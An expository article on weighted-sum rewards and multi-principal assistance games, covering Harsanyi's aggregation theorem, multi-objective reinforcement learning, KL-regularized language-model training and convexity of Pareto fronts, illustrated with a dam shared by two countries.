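# Weighted-sum rewards and multi-principal assistance games as designs for AI that serves several stakeholders

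## One AI, several principals, and Harsanyi's theorem

Weighted-sum rewards and multi-principal assistance games are two designs for an AI system that acts for several people, organisations or states. These parties, called the system's principals, seldom all want the same thing. A company's chatbot serves both the company and the chatbot's users, and the control software for a shared river may serve two governments. Such a system needs a way to find out what its principals want and a rule for choosing one course of action when their wishes conflict.

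Both designs take their rule from welfare economics, which compares outcomes for whole groups. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi argued that a group should rank its options by a weighted sum, which multiplies the value each member places on an option by a fixed weight and adds the results. In the first design, called linear scalarization, developers apply this sum to the reward signals that train the system. In the second, the assistance game, the system starts without information about what its principals value, infers it from what they do, and acts on the weighted sum of the inferred values.

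### A dam with two owners

Suppose two countries, North and South, share an AI that runs a dam on their common river. The AI can follow one of three plans. Plan A suits North, plan B suits South, and plan C is a compromise.

| Plan | Utility for North | Utility for South |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

A utility is a number for how much a principal values an outcome. Utilities carry more information than a ranking because they also reflect the principal's choices between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose North's government can have either plan C for certain or a gamble that brings plan A with some probability and plan B otherwise. North takes the gamble if the chance of A is 95% and takes C if it is 5%. At some probability in between, North is indifferent. If that probability is 60%, then C has utility 6 on a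 scale where B is 0 and A is 10.

With utilities built this way, North always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A coin toss between A and B has an expected utility of 5 for North, so North prefers C. Such a scale exists for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions listed in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025). The person can compare any two lotteries. The comparisons never run in a circle. Small enough changes in probability do not overturn a strict preference. If one lottery is better than another, it stays better when someone mixes the same chance of a third lottery into both, a condition known as independence. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so North could also write 100, 60 and 0. This choice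 does not affect North's preferences, but it matters when someone adds North's utilities to South's.

A policy is a rule that fixes what the AI does in each situation, such as how far to open the gates at each water level in each month. Plans A, B and C are policies. A deterministic policy always does the same thing in the same situation, while a stochastic policy may choose at random. When developers train a policy by trial and error, the AI receives a reward after each step, which is a number that scores that step alone. With two principals, it can receive two rewards, one for each country. The total reward that a policy collects over time is its return. Developers who use returns in place of utilities assume that the two match. This assumption is about the reward design and is not part of Harsanyi's argument.

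A policy is Pareto optimal if no change to it would benefit one principal without harming another. Plans A, B and C are all Pareto optimal. Tossing a coin between A and B is not, because the toss is worth 5 to each country and C is worth 6 to each. Pareto optimality therefore rules out the coin toss but doesn't help the AI choose among the three plans. To choose, the AI needs a social welfare function, a formula that turns the principals' utilities into one score for the group. C scores highest whether the formula is the sum of the utilities (12 to 10) or the minimum (6 to 0). But if C were worth only 4 to each country, A and B would have the highest sum while C would still have the highest minimum, so using the sum needs a justification.

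### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave a reason that does not start from addition at all. Imagine a representative who has to rank lotteries over plans on behalf of both countries. The representative could be a person, a joint commission or the dam's AI. Harsanyi made three assumptions:

- Each principal ranks lotteries by expected utility.
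- The representative also ranks lotteries by expected utility, on a scale of its own.
- If every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the representative. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that there are fixed numbers a, b and c such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a · N(p) + b · S(p) + c

where W(p) is the representative's expected utility, N(p) is North's and S(p) is South's. The constant c is the same for every lottery and never affects a ranking, so the representative in effect ranks by a weighted sum. With more principals there are more terms and nothing else changes.

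The assumption that the representative ranks by expected utility is open to dispute, although Harsanyi called the philosophical assumptions behind this result "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin and Pivato, 2018, *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*). If plan C is removed and the countries are weighted equally, A and B have the same score. A representative who ranks by expected utility must then give a coin toss between A and B that same score. Many people would say the toss is better, since it gives each country a chance. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967, and anyone who accepts it has to reject independence for the group, though they can still accept it for each country. Harsanyi answered that groups are not exempt from the rules of rational choice, and the theorem's force depends on that answer.

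### The proof for two countries

The proof uses two different lotteries between which both countries are indifferent, because the representative must then be indifferent too. No two different lotteries over plans A, B and C give both countries the same expected utilities, so we add a plan D, which leaves the dam idle and is worth 0 to each country. The zero of the representative's scale is arbitrary, so we set D's score to 0. We write the representative's scores for plans A and B as 10a and 10b, and need to find what score C can have.

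Compare a coin toss between A and B with a lottery that brings C with probability 5/6 and D otherwise. The toss is worth 5 to each country. The lottery with C is worth 5/6 × 6, which is also 5, to each country. Both countries are indifferent, so the representative must be as well. The representative scores the toss at ½ × 10a + ½ × 10b, or 5a + 5b, and scores the other lottery at 5/6 of W(C). Setting the two equal gives

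W(C) = 6a + 6b

which is North's utility from C times a, plus South's utility from C times b.

The same argument works for any plan X worth n to North and s to South, where neither value is negative. One lottery gives X with a small probability q and D otherwise. Another gives A with probability qn/10, B with probability qs/10, and D otherwise. Each lottery is worth qn to North and qs to South, so the representative must score them equally, and dividing by q leaves W(X) = an + bs. If X is worth less than zero to a country, the same comparison works after adding some probability of that country's favourite plan to the lottery containing X. The weighted sum follows from the arithmetic of probabilities, without assuming that welfare adds up across countries.

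Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem in much the same way for two people, Ann and Bob, who are to receive fruit. They compare two coin tosses. One gives the fruit they like to both people or to neither, and the other gives it to exactly one of them. Each person has the same odds in both tosses. They point out that Harsanyi's own proof needs an assumption he did not state until 1992, roughly that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. The dam proof relies on a similar assumption when it introduces plan D. Later proofs do without the assumption, but then more than one set of weights may fit the same representative. In the extreme case where North and South agree about every lottery, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 produce exactly the same ranking as 0.9 and 0.1.

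### Keeping the weights positive

So far, the weights a and b can be negative. A representative who scores each lottery by North's expected utility minus South's satisfies Pareto indifference, yet rates plan C the same as an idle dam, since 6 − 6 = 0. If both weights were negative, the representative would prefer the idle dam. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) explain in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* that Pareto indifference allows a group preference opposite to the preferences of the members.

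Strict Pareto makes both weights positive. It requires the representative to prefer one lottery to another whenever every principal finds it at least as good and at least one principal prefers it. Plan A is better than D for North and no worse for South, so the representative must score A above 0, which makes a positive. Plan B shows in the same way that b is positive. A weaker condition, requiring only that the representative find a lottery at least as good whenever every principal does, would rule out negative weights but still allow a weight of zero, and the AI could then ignore South altogether. Harsanyi's main statement of the theorem used indifference, and he suggested the stronger condition in a footnote of the same paper.

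With positive weights, the dam problem has a definite answer. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so let North's weight be w and South's 1 − w. Plan A scores 10w, plan B scores 10(1 − w), and plan C scores 6w + 6(1 − w), which is always 6. C beats A when w is below 0.6, and it beats B when w is above 0.4. The AI therefore chooses the compromise, plan C, when North's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, it gives one country everything it wants. South's utility drops abruptly from 6 to 0 if North's weight goes from 0.59 to 0.61.

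### Does the sum measure welfare?

Harsanyi thought he had found a foundation for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but rejected this interpretation. In 1986 he called the result "primarily a representation theorem", a remark that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) take as their starting point in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities come from choices among gambles, whereas utilitarians care about how well off people are. North's 6 for plan C means that North would swap C for a 60% chance of A, not that C leaves North 60% as well off as A would.

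The difference between utility and well-being can change the decision. Suppose plan C gives each country a well-being of 3.6, on a scale where a country's favourite plan gives it 10 and its least favourite gives it 0. Suppose also that both governments are cautious about gambles, so that each one's utility is the square root of ten times its well-being. The utilities are then 10, 6 and 0, as in the table. With equal weights, C has a higher total utility than A or B (12 against 10) but a lower total well-being (7.2 against 10). An AI that maximized Harsanyi's sum would give extra weight to gains in well-being for whoever is worse off, as the view that philosophers call prioritarianism recommends.

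John Weymark, another economist, made a related point in 1991. The expected-utility scale is convenient, but any other scale that keeps the lotteries in the same order describes the same preferences. Applying a curved, increasing function to each country's expected utilities leaves its preferences unchanged, but the group's formula then generally stops being a weighted sum. On this view, Harsanyi's formula is linear because of the scale he chose.

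Fleurbaey and Mongin answer by starting with a utilitarian of the old kind, who adds up well-being and has so far ranked only outcomes that are certain. They then ask this utilitarian to rank lotteries too, in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Under some technical assumptions (that the utilities are continuous and vary enough between people), they prove that the well-being numbers must themselves be expected-utility numbers. The dam example shows why. The utilitarian from the square-root example scores A and B at 10 each and C at 7.2. By the rules of expected utility, a coin toss between A and B is then as good as A, and so better than C. But both countries prefer C to the toss. This utilitarian must overrule a unanimous preference, give up expected utility, or revise the well-being numbers.

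That is a good reply only to a utilitarian who wants to keep Harsanyi's conditions. Someone who thinks both governments are too timid for their own citizens' good will gladly toss the coin over their objections. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim to have dealt with Sen's criticism, not to have proved utilitarianism, and they derive a weighted sum whose weights need not be equal.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Greaves doubts that "well-being" ever referred to a definite quantity that Harsanyi could have gotten wrong. Anyone can tell which of two cubic packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the side, the face or the volume, and ordinary usage does not settle which. If talk of well-being was similarly imprecise before decision theory, then Harsanyi picked one way of making it precise, and the dispute is largely about words.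 Greaves does concede that his theorems support at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Mongin and Pivato take an intermediate position. They hold that Sen's argument establishes that utility might fail to measure welfare, but that a critic who says it does fail needs a separate argument.

This debate matters less to the dam's operators than its length suggests. If both governments want an AI that ranks lotteries by expected utility and never goes against a preference they share, they have asked for a weighted sum of their utilities, whatever anyone calls it. They need to rebut Sen's objection only if they also want to claim that the AI maximizes the two countries' total welfare.

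### What the theorem does not settle

Harsanyi proved that weights exist but did not identify them, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) observe in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy his conditions, and so do 0.99 and 0.01. The weights also have no meaning apart from the utility scales, since doubling all of South's utilities has the same effect as doubling its weight. The original theorem concerns one fixed set of preferences, so if North's wishes change, it does not require the representative to keep the old weights. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proved a version that covers many sets of preferences together, in which the weights can stay the same while the preferences vary.

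The lotteries in Harsanyi's proof have known odds, like a roulette wheel, but the odds of a drought on the river are not known. If North and South disagree about those odds and also want different things, Harsanyi's premises, with strict Pareto included, generally contradict one another.

Finally, the theorem takes the utilities as given. A real system has to infer them from what its principals say or do, which gives each principal a motive to misreport. Even honest answers can mislead. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) takes the average utility of all users as the target for language models and cites Harsanyi as justification. In the usual training method, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers fit a single utility function to all the choices, as if one person had made them. Suppose 70% of users mildly favour an answer (utility 1, against 0 for the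 alternative) and 30% detest it (utility −10). The average is −2.3, so the model should avoid the answer. But in the standard model of noisy choice, the mild supporters pick it about 73% of the time and the opponents almost never do, so it wins about 51% of all comparisons. The fitted utility is therefore positive, and training steers the model towards the answer. Once opponents reject an answer almost every time, disliking it more has almost no further effect on the fitted utility.

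## Training a policy on a weighted sum of rewards

Harsanyi's rule lets the owners of the dam rank any list of plans, but a real controller does not start with a list. It has to search all the possible ways of opening and closing the gates for a good policy, usually by trial and error. Linear scalarization makes the weighted sum the objective of that search.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning, the standard form of training by trial and error, treats a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a probability for each starting state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define a multi-objective Markov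 decision process as the same thing with a list of rewards at each step in place of a single one. With one reward per principal, training runs as follows:

1. The designer fixes a positive weight for each principal, so that the weights sum to 1.
2. The AI observes the state and takes an action.
3. The environment returns one reward per principal.
4. The training program multiplies each reward by that principal's weight and adds the results.
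5. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy, using this total as the reward, and the loop goes back to step 2.

The algorithm in the last step needs no changes, because it receives one number per step as usual.

### Two seasons at the dam

Suppose North sells electricity and wants a high water level, while South irrigates its fields and wants water released. The reservoir is full at the start of spring. The AI chooses in spring, and again in summer, whether to store or release water.

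| Situation | Action | Reward for North | Reward for South | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Store | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Spring | Release | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Summer, reservoir full | Store | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Summer, reservoir full | Release | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Summer, reservoir low | Store | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Summer, reservoir low | Release | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Plan A is to store in both seasons, plan B is to release in both, and plan C is to store in spring and release in summer. Adding up the two seasons without discounting gives each plan the same values as before. Releasing in spring and storing in summer is worth 3 and 4 to the two countries, so both prefer plan C.

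The learning algorithm receives only the last column. In summer, releasing is better whether the reservoir is full (4 against 3) or low (3 against 1.5). In spring, storing and releasing both earn 2, but storing leads to a summer worth 4 rather than 3, for a total of 6 rather than 5. The algorithm therefore chooses plan C with a score of 6. This equals the weighted sum of C's two returns, although the algorithm never computed either country's return. If North's weight is 0.7, the same procedure chooses plan A with a score of 7.

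### Why it works

The two ways of scoring a policy agree because averaging and discounted adding are both linear. If w is the list of weights and r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the lists of rewards at each step, then

w · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = E[w · r₀ + γ(w · r₁) + γ²(w · r₂) + …]

where the dot means "multiply each entry by its weight and add", and E is the expected value. The left side is the weighted sum of the principals' expected returns, which is what Harsanyi's rule asks for. The right side is what the algorithm maximizes. The step from one to the other needs a single discount factor for all principals.

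The Bellman equation also survives. It describes the best achievable total V from a state s, with s′ as the next state:

V(s) = the maximum over actions of E[w · r + γV(s′)]

The backward calculation for the dam used this equation, and most standard algorithms rely on it. Roijers and colleagues stress that it holds only if the return is a sum of rewards over time. It fails for a rule such as "maximize the minimum". Under plan C, the smaller reward is 0 in spring and 2 in summer, for a total of 2, but the smaller return is 6. With a weighted sum, however, some deterministic policy is always among the best.

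A policy that maximizes a weighted sum of the principals' rewards, with every weight positive, is also Pareto optimal. If another policy gave some principal more reward and no principal less, its weighted sum would be higher, which contradicts the assumption that the first policy maximizes the sum.

The proof fails if a weight is zero. With all the weight on North, a policy worth 10 to North and 3 to South would tie with plan A, and the AI might choose either. The proof also requires an exact maximum, which a neural network rarely reaches. The converse is false, since some Pareto-optimal policies maximize no weighted sum.

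### Criteria are not principals

Most research on multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) involves one principal with several objectives. Roijers and colleagues give the examples of a traffic system that balances delay against throughput and a vehicle that balances travel time against fuel. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses several operating criteria of one grid as its objectives. The weights in such work describe one owner's preferences, and Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to think that these are linear. They may be linear if each criterion has a market price. Roijers and colleagues imagine an owner who mines two minerals, each sold at a price per kilo, but add that the owner might still prefer a less productive site with both minerals, to satisfy different clients.

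Training a policy on a weighted sum of rewards applies Harsanyi's theorem only if each reward represents one principal's utility. The rewards may instead measure qualities of the output, as when a chatbot is trained with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. Those weights don't amount to equal weight for two groups of people. The code is identical in either case, so the difference is easy to miss.

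Criteria can still help in combining the stakeholders' preferences. Suppose both countries care about power and irrigation, with North weighting them 0.8 and 0.2 and South 0.1 and 0.9. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) suggests estimating each party's weights and averaging them as a default compromise, which here gives 0.45 and 0.55. If both utilities are weighted sums of the two criteria, a policy's score under the averaged weights is the average of the two utilities. The default is then Harsanyi's rule with equal weights, with each country's utility scaled so that its weights on the criteria sum to 1.

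In *APPA* (2026), for example, the rewards do represent people. *APPA* combines reward scores from different groups and feeds the result into an otherwise unchanged training algorithm for language models. Its combination rule adapts during training, so it isn't a sum with fixed weights.

### Training before anyone knows the weights

North and South may still be negotiating when training starts, or may want to see the results of different weights before agreeing to any. Roijers and colleagues point out that members of committees and legislatures often find it easier to choose among actual alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs. In either case, the designer needs good policies for many different weights.

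The obvious method is to do one training run for each set of weights. Felten, Talbi and Danoy call this the "vanilla outer loop" in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023). The number of runs grows quickly with the number of principals. If weights move in steps of 0.1, two principals need 11 runs, three need 66 and five need 1,001. Many of these runs are also redundant. In the dam example, all 11 runs would produce only plans A, B and C.

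Optimistic linear support avoids much of this waste by using the results so far to pick the next weights. Mossalam, Assael and colleagues combined it with deep neural networks in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Each policy's score is a straight line when plotted against North's weight w. The best score available from the policies found so far follows the highest line at each weight, and it bends where a different line becomes the highest. The weights at these bends are called corner weights, and the method looks there for better policies.

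In the dam example, training at w = 1 and w = 0 finds plans A and B. Their lines, 10w and 10(1 − w), cross at w = 0.5, where both plans score 5. No policy can give either country more than 10, so an undiscovered policy could score at most 10 there, an improvement of 5. Training at 0.5 finds plan C, which scores 6. The new corners are at 0.4 and 0.6, where the known plans score 6. Because 6 is the best score at w = 0.5, no policy's two returns can add up to more than 12. A policy could therefore score at most 6.8 at w = 0.6, by giving 10 to North and 2 to South. Training at both corners finds nothing better than 6, so the search ends after five runs. Plans A, B and C form a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every possible choice of weights.

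*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that a search of this type ends after finitely many runs with an optimal policy for every corner weight, if there are finitely many states and actions and each run finds an optimum. This guarantee does not extend to deep learning, so Mossalam and colleagues use the optimistic bound only to choose which corner to try first. They also save work by starting each run from the network trained at the nearest earlier weights. Resetting the network's last layer before each run worked better than reusing the whole network.

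*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) gives a method for small problems whose dynamics the designer knows completely. It proves that neighbouring deterministic policies on the Pareto front almost always differ in a single state. Plans A and C, for instance, differ only in what the AI does with a full reservoir in summer. An algorithm therefore needs to solve only one weighted problem, and can then move along the front from one policy to the next.

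A finished set of policies remains useful if the countries renegotiate the weights. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) keep a separate value estimate for each objective, so scoring an old policy under new weights takes only multiplication and addition. In each state, the AI then picks the action with the highest estimated value under any stored policy. With exact estimates, this is never worse than the best stored policy, and it is optimal if the set is a complete convex coverage set.

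### One policy that takes the weights as input

Another option is to train a single network that receives the weights along with the state. During training, the program repeatedly draws new weights and uses them to calculate the network's reward. Afterwards, the operators can enter any weights without retraining.

Such a network may learn to behave the same way whatever weights it is given. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found this in several earlier methods on a simulated humanoid robot. They added a penalty that pushes the network's behaviour to change in proportion to the change in weights.

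They also argue that most methods add up the rewards too early. Many algorithms learn from an action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. If an action's advantage is +3 for North and −3 for South, the total at equal weights is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that step. In their experiments, adding early removed 60–65% of the combined size of the advantages. Their method instead computes a separate update for each objective, limits the size of each, and only then applies the weights. They score methods by hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that the discovered policies match or beat. On a simulated four-legged robot with two objectives, their method scored 288,000 and the best competing method scored 117,000 with the same amount of experience.

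The large improvement must come from a better search for good policies, because a total of zero is correct when the weights are equal and an action helps North exactly as much as it hurts South. However, the separately limited updates no longer add up exactly to an update on the weighted sum.

*GDPO* (2026) makes a similar change in language-model training, where a common method compares several answers to the same prompt and rescales their scores to a standard average and spread. If the program adds the rewards before rescaling, a pair of answers with totals of 0 and 1 gets the same rescaled scores as a pair with totals of 0 and 2. GDPO rescales each reward separately and then adds them, which preserves the difference. When the rewards belong to different principals, rescaling South's rewards amounts to changing South's weight.

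### The language-model version

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the model usually receives its rewards when the answer is complete. The rewards come from reward models, networks trained to predict how much people will like an answer. Each principal needs a reward model fitted to its own judgments, because pooled comparisons can favour an answer with negative average utility, as in the example from Aouad and colleagues.

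Developers also add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. Reward models are imperfect, and without a penalty the policy may drift towards odd answers that score well by exploiting their errors. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, write the objective in a general form whose usual version is

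E[w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero if the two models are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution, which *EXACT* (2026) derives for a single reward. Fix a prompt and write R(y) for the weighted sum of rewards. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must not raise the objective. This requires R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same constant for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

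π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the weighted reward divided by the penalty strength. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets this as a form of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential in the role of the evidence. With several principals, the exponential of a sum splits into a product, so each principal contributes its own factor.

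Because of the penalty, the trained model doesn't always choose the option with the highest weighted sum. Suppose a language model recommends one of the three dam plans, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. At equal weights, plans A, B and C score 5, 5 and 6. With β = 1, the trained model recommends C about 58% of the time and A and B about 21% each. With β = 0.25, it recommends C about 96% of the time. With β = 1, each country's expected utility is about 5.6, but both would get 6 if the model always recommended C. The Pareto guarantee therefore no longer holds for the principals alone, because the model is also trained to stay close to the reference model.

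But the penalty makes the policy respond more smoothly to the weights. Moving North's weight from 0.59 to 0.61 cuts South's expected utility from about 3.6 to 3.2 when β = 1, and from 6 to 0 without a penalty.

Training a large model for every set of weights is expensive, and a model trained for one set may serve others badly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) calls this loss of flexibility a "capability tax". Kim and colleagues reduce the number of training runs with an algorithm related to optimistic linear support. It trains a model at new weights only if it can't prove that an existing one is close enough to the best. In a test with four reward dimensions, 11 or 12 runs covered a grid of 14,911 sets of weights, and keeping five of the resulting models was enough. The reduction was much smaller in a task with two rewards and a 13-point grid,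 which took between 6 and 13 runs.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the weights into the prompt of a single model instead. Their system, MAESTRO, starts each prompt with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and trains the model on the matching weighted sum, which they write without a penalty term. During training, a second procedure shifts the weights towards those on which the model currently performs worst. This affects only training, and users still choose the weights afterwards.

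With Llama 2 7B as the base model, training MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for eleven separate runs, one per set of weights. MAESTRO matched or beat the separately trained models on the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model listed some if all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights, it added advice about local laws and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

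Lee and colleagues tested the method on criteria rather than principals, but it could also use one reward model for North and another for South. Whoever writes the prompt would then set the weights, so the two countries would have to agree on who controls the prompt.

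## Which compromises a weighted sum can and cannot reach

Even a designer who can train a good policy for any weights may find that no weights produce the compromise the principals want. The usual warning is that linear scalarization finds only the convex part of the Pareto front, where the front bulges outwards, and misses any policy in a dent. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that fixed weights "provably" fail on fronts with dents, and they apply the warning to language models. Whether a front has dents depends on which policies the AI may use, and especially on whether it may choose at random.

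### A plan that no weights select

Suppose a drought lowers the utility of plan C to 4 for each country but doesn't affect plans A and B. C is still Pareto optimal among the three plans, since A is worse for South and B is worse for North. With weight w on North, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C scores 4 whatever the weights. The better of A and B always scores at least 5, so no weights select C, even though it is the only plan that benefits both countries.

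A graph shows why, with each plan as a point, North's utility on the horizontal axis and South's on the vertical axis. Points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximizing the sum means moving this line up and to the right, without changing its slope, until it touches the last plan. Before the drought, C was at (6, 6), above the straight segment from A to B, so a line with a suitable slope touched it last. C is now at (4, 4), below that segment, so a line of any slope reaches A or B after it passes C.

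A set of points is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its members. A front is convex where the region beneath it is convex, and non-convex (some authors say "concave") where it has a dent. A rubber band stretched around all the points would touch the ones a weighted sum can reach but not the ones in the dents.

### Drawing lots

A fair coin toss between A and B is worth 5 to each country. If both maximize expected utility, as Harsanyi assumes, both prefer the toss to plan C. If the AI can toss a coin, then, C is no longer Pareto optimal, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it. Taking turns works nearly as well. If the AI follows plan A in odd years and plan B in even years, and the countries discount by a factor of 0.95 per year, the country that goes first gets the equivalent of 5.13 a year and the other gets 4.87.

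North's utilities already account for any dislike of gambling, so it cannot object to the toss on that ground. It would swap C for a 40% chance of A, so it must prefer a 50% chance of A to C. If both governments preferred C to the toss, each would have a utility above 5 for C, and equal weights would select it.

Lotteries fill in the segments between all the available points, so the resulting region has no dents. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this region, for tasks scored by their average cost per step, as a flat-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies. With K objectives, a mixture of at most K of those policies is enough to reach the best result under any rule that counts it as an improvement when one objective gains and none loses. For two countries, a lottery over at most two plans is therefore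 always enough.

### Why ordinary stochastic policies are enough

A lottery over whole plans requires the AI to draw once and remember the result. Most trained policies can't do this because they are stationary, meaning they choose based only on the current state, with the same probabilities every time. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set of values stationary policies can achieve is convex if the problem has finitely many states and actions and discounts future rewards. Researchers had believed for over a decade that this set had an irregular shape with dents.

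The two-season dam shows how a policy can work without memory. In spring, the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to store or release water. In summer, it stores if the reservoir is full and releases if it is low. The water level depends on the toss, so the AI completes plan A or plan B without remembering the result, and each country expects 5.

The general proof begins with a change to the policy in a single state. As the AI shifts probability there from one action to another, the list of returns moves along a straight line, though at an uneven speed. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, one action leaves the state forever, and another leads immediately back to it. If the AI chooses between them with equal probability, the returns move only 9% of the way from the value of always leaving to the value of always staying, because the AI chooses again each time it comes back to the state and soon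 leaves. To move the returns halfway, the AI must choose to stay 91% of the time.

Next, take a policy that is not optimal for any weights, even negative ones. Small changes to this policy can move its returns in any direction. Changes in single states move the returns in various directions, and combining them gives more directions. If the combinations did not cover every direction, then by Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, there would be weights for which no single-state change raises the weighted sum. But the weighted sum is a single reward, and with a single reward, a policy that no single-state change can improve is optimal. The policy would then be optimal for those weights, which contradicts the assumption.

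Consider the segment between the returns of two such policies. For any weights, a point on the segment scores no more than the better of the two ends, and neither end is optimal, so no point on the segment is optimal either. The designer can therefore adjust the policy continuously from one end to the other, and every point on the segment is the return of some policy. The remaining policies lie on the outer edge, and their returns are limits of returns already covered, so the whole set is convex.

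A line can touch a convex set at any point of its edge without cutting through it. If the point is Pareto optimal, the line's slope corresponds to nonnegative weights, one of which may be zero, and the point is optimal for those weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) also concludes that solving the weighted problem for all weights finds every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be stochastic.

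Lu, Herman and Yu also give a shorter proof, based on older work on decision processes with constraints. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the AI takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. These numbers are called occupancy measures, and for every state s they satisfy

Σ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s and P is the probability of moving to s. The left side adds over the actions in s, and the right side adds over all earlier states and actions. Any solution without negative numbers belongs to a stationary policy, which takes each action in proportion to its count. The average of two solutions is another solution. Each principal's return is the sum of the counts multiplied by that principal's rewards, so the average of two attainable lists of returns is attainable too.

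The argument uses the same P for all principals. If North and South expect different amounts of rain, the same policy has different occupancy measures under the two forecasts, and the proof no longer applies.

### Ties between the corners

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training with those weights may still miss the compromise. In the drought, a weight of 0.51 on North selects plan A, which gives North everything, while a weight of 0.49 selects plan B, which gives South everything. At exactly 0.5, plan A, plan B and every lottery between them score 5, so the algorithm may return any of them, and no weights make the fair toss the only top-scoring option.

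An example from Lu, Herman and Yu has the same structure. There are two states and two actions, and each action leads to either state with probability ½. In state 1, the actions earn (1, 5) and (5, 1) on the two objectives. In state 2, they earn (10, 1) and (5, 2). With a discount factor of 0.5 and a start in state 1, the four deterministic policies have these values:

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Optimal if the weight on objective 1 is |
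|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Second | 4 | 8.5 | at most 1/6 |
| First | First | 6.5 | 8 | from 1/6 to 1/2 |
| Second | First | 12.5 | 2 | at least 1/2 |
| Second | Second | 10 | 2.5 | never |

The policy in the last row resembles plan C in the drought. None of the other three policies beats it on both objectives, but no weights make it optimal. A stochastic policy that takes the second action in state 1 with probability 7/12 and always takes the first action in state 2 does better, with values of 10 and 4.5. This policy is optimal only if both weights are ½, and it then ties with two deterministic policies.

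Almost all Pareto-optimal values in such problems need a stochastic policy, but a weighted sum leads to a deterministic one for almost all weights. Lu, Herman and Yu give this as one reason why existing algorithms find so few compromises. Another is that most reinforcement-learning algorithms tend to produce deterministic policies anyway.

### Rounding off the corners

To fix this, they add a bonus for random behaviour to every objective. The bonus is a strongly concave function of the action probabilities, so a mix of two different ways of acting always gets a larger bonus than the average of their two bonuses. They use entropy, which is greatest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus breaks the ties and rounds off the corners of the front. Each set of positive weights then has exactly one best list of values, and a small change in the weights changes those values only slightly.

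Their algorithm, CAPQL, adds this bonus to a standard method that takes the weights as input. On four simulated robots, with five training runs each, it outperformed earlier methods based on linear weights. However, a strong bonus can reduce final performance because it changes the problem. On one of the robots, a stronger bonus made learning faster and more stable, but final performance fell at the highest of the four settings.

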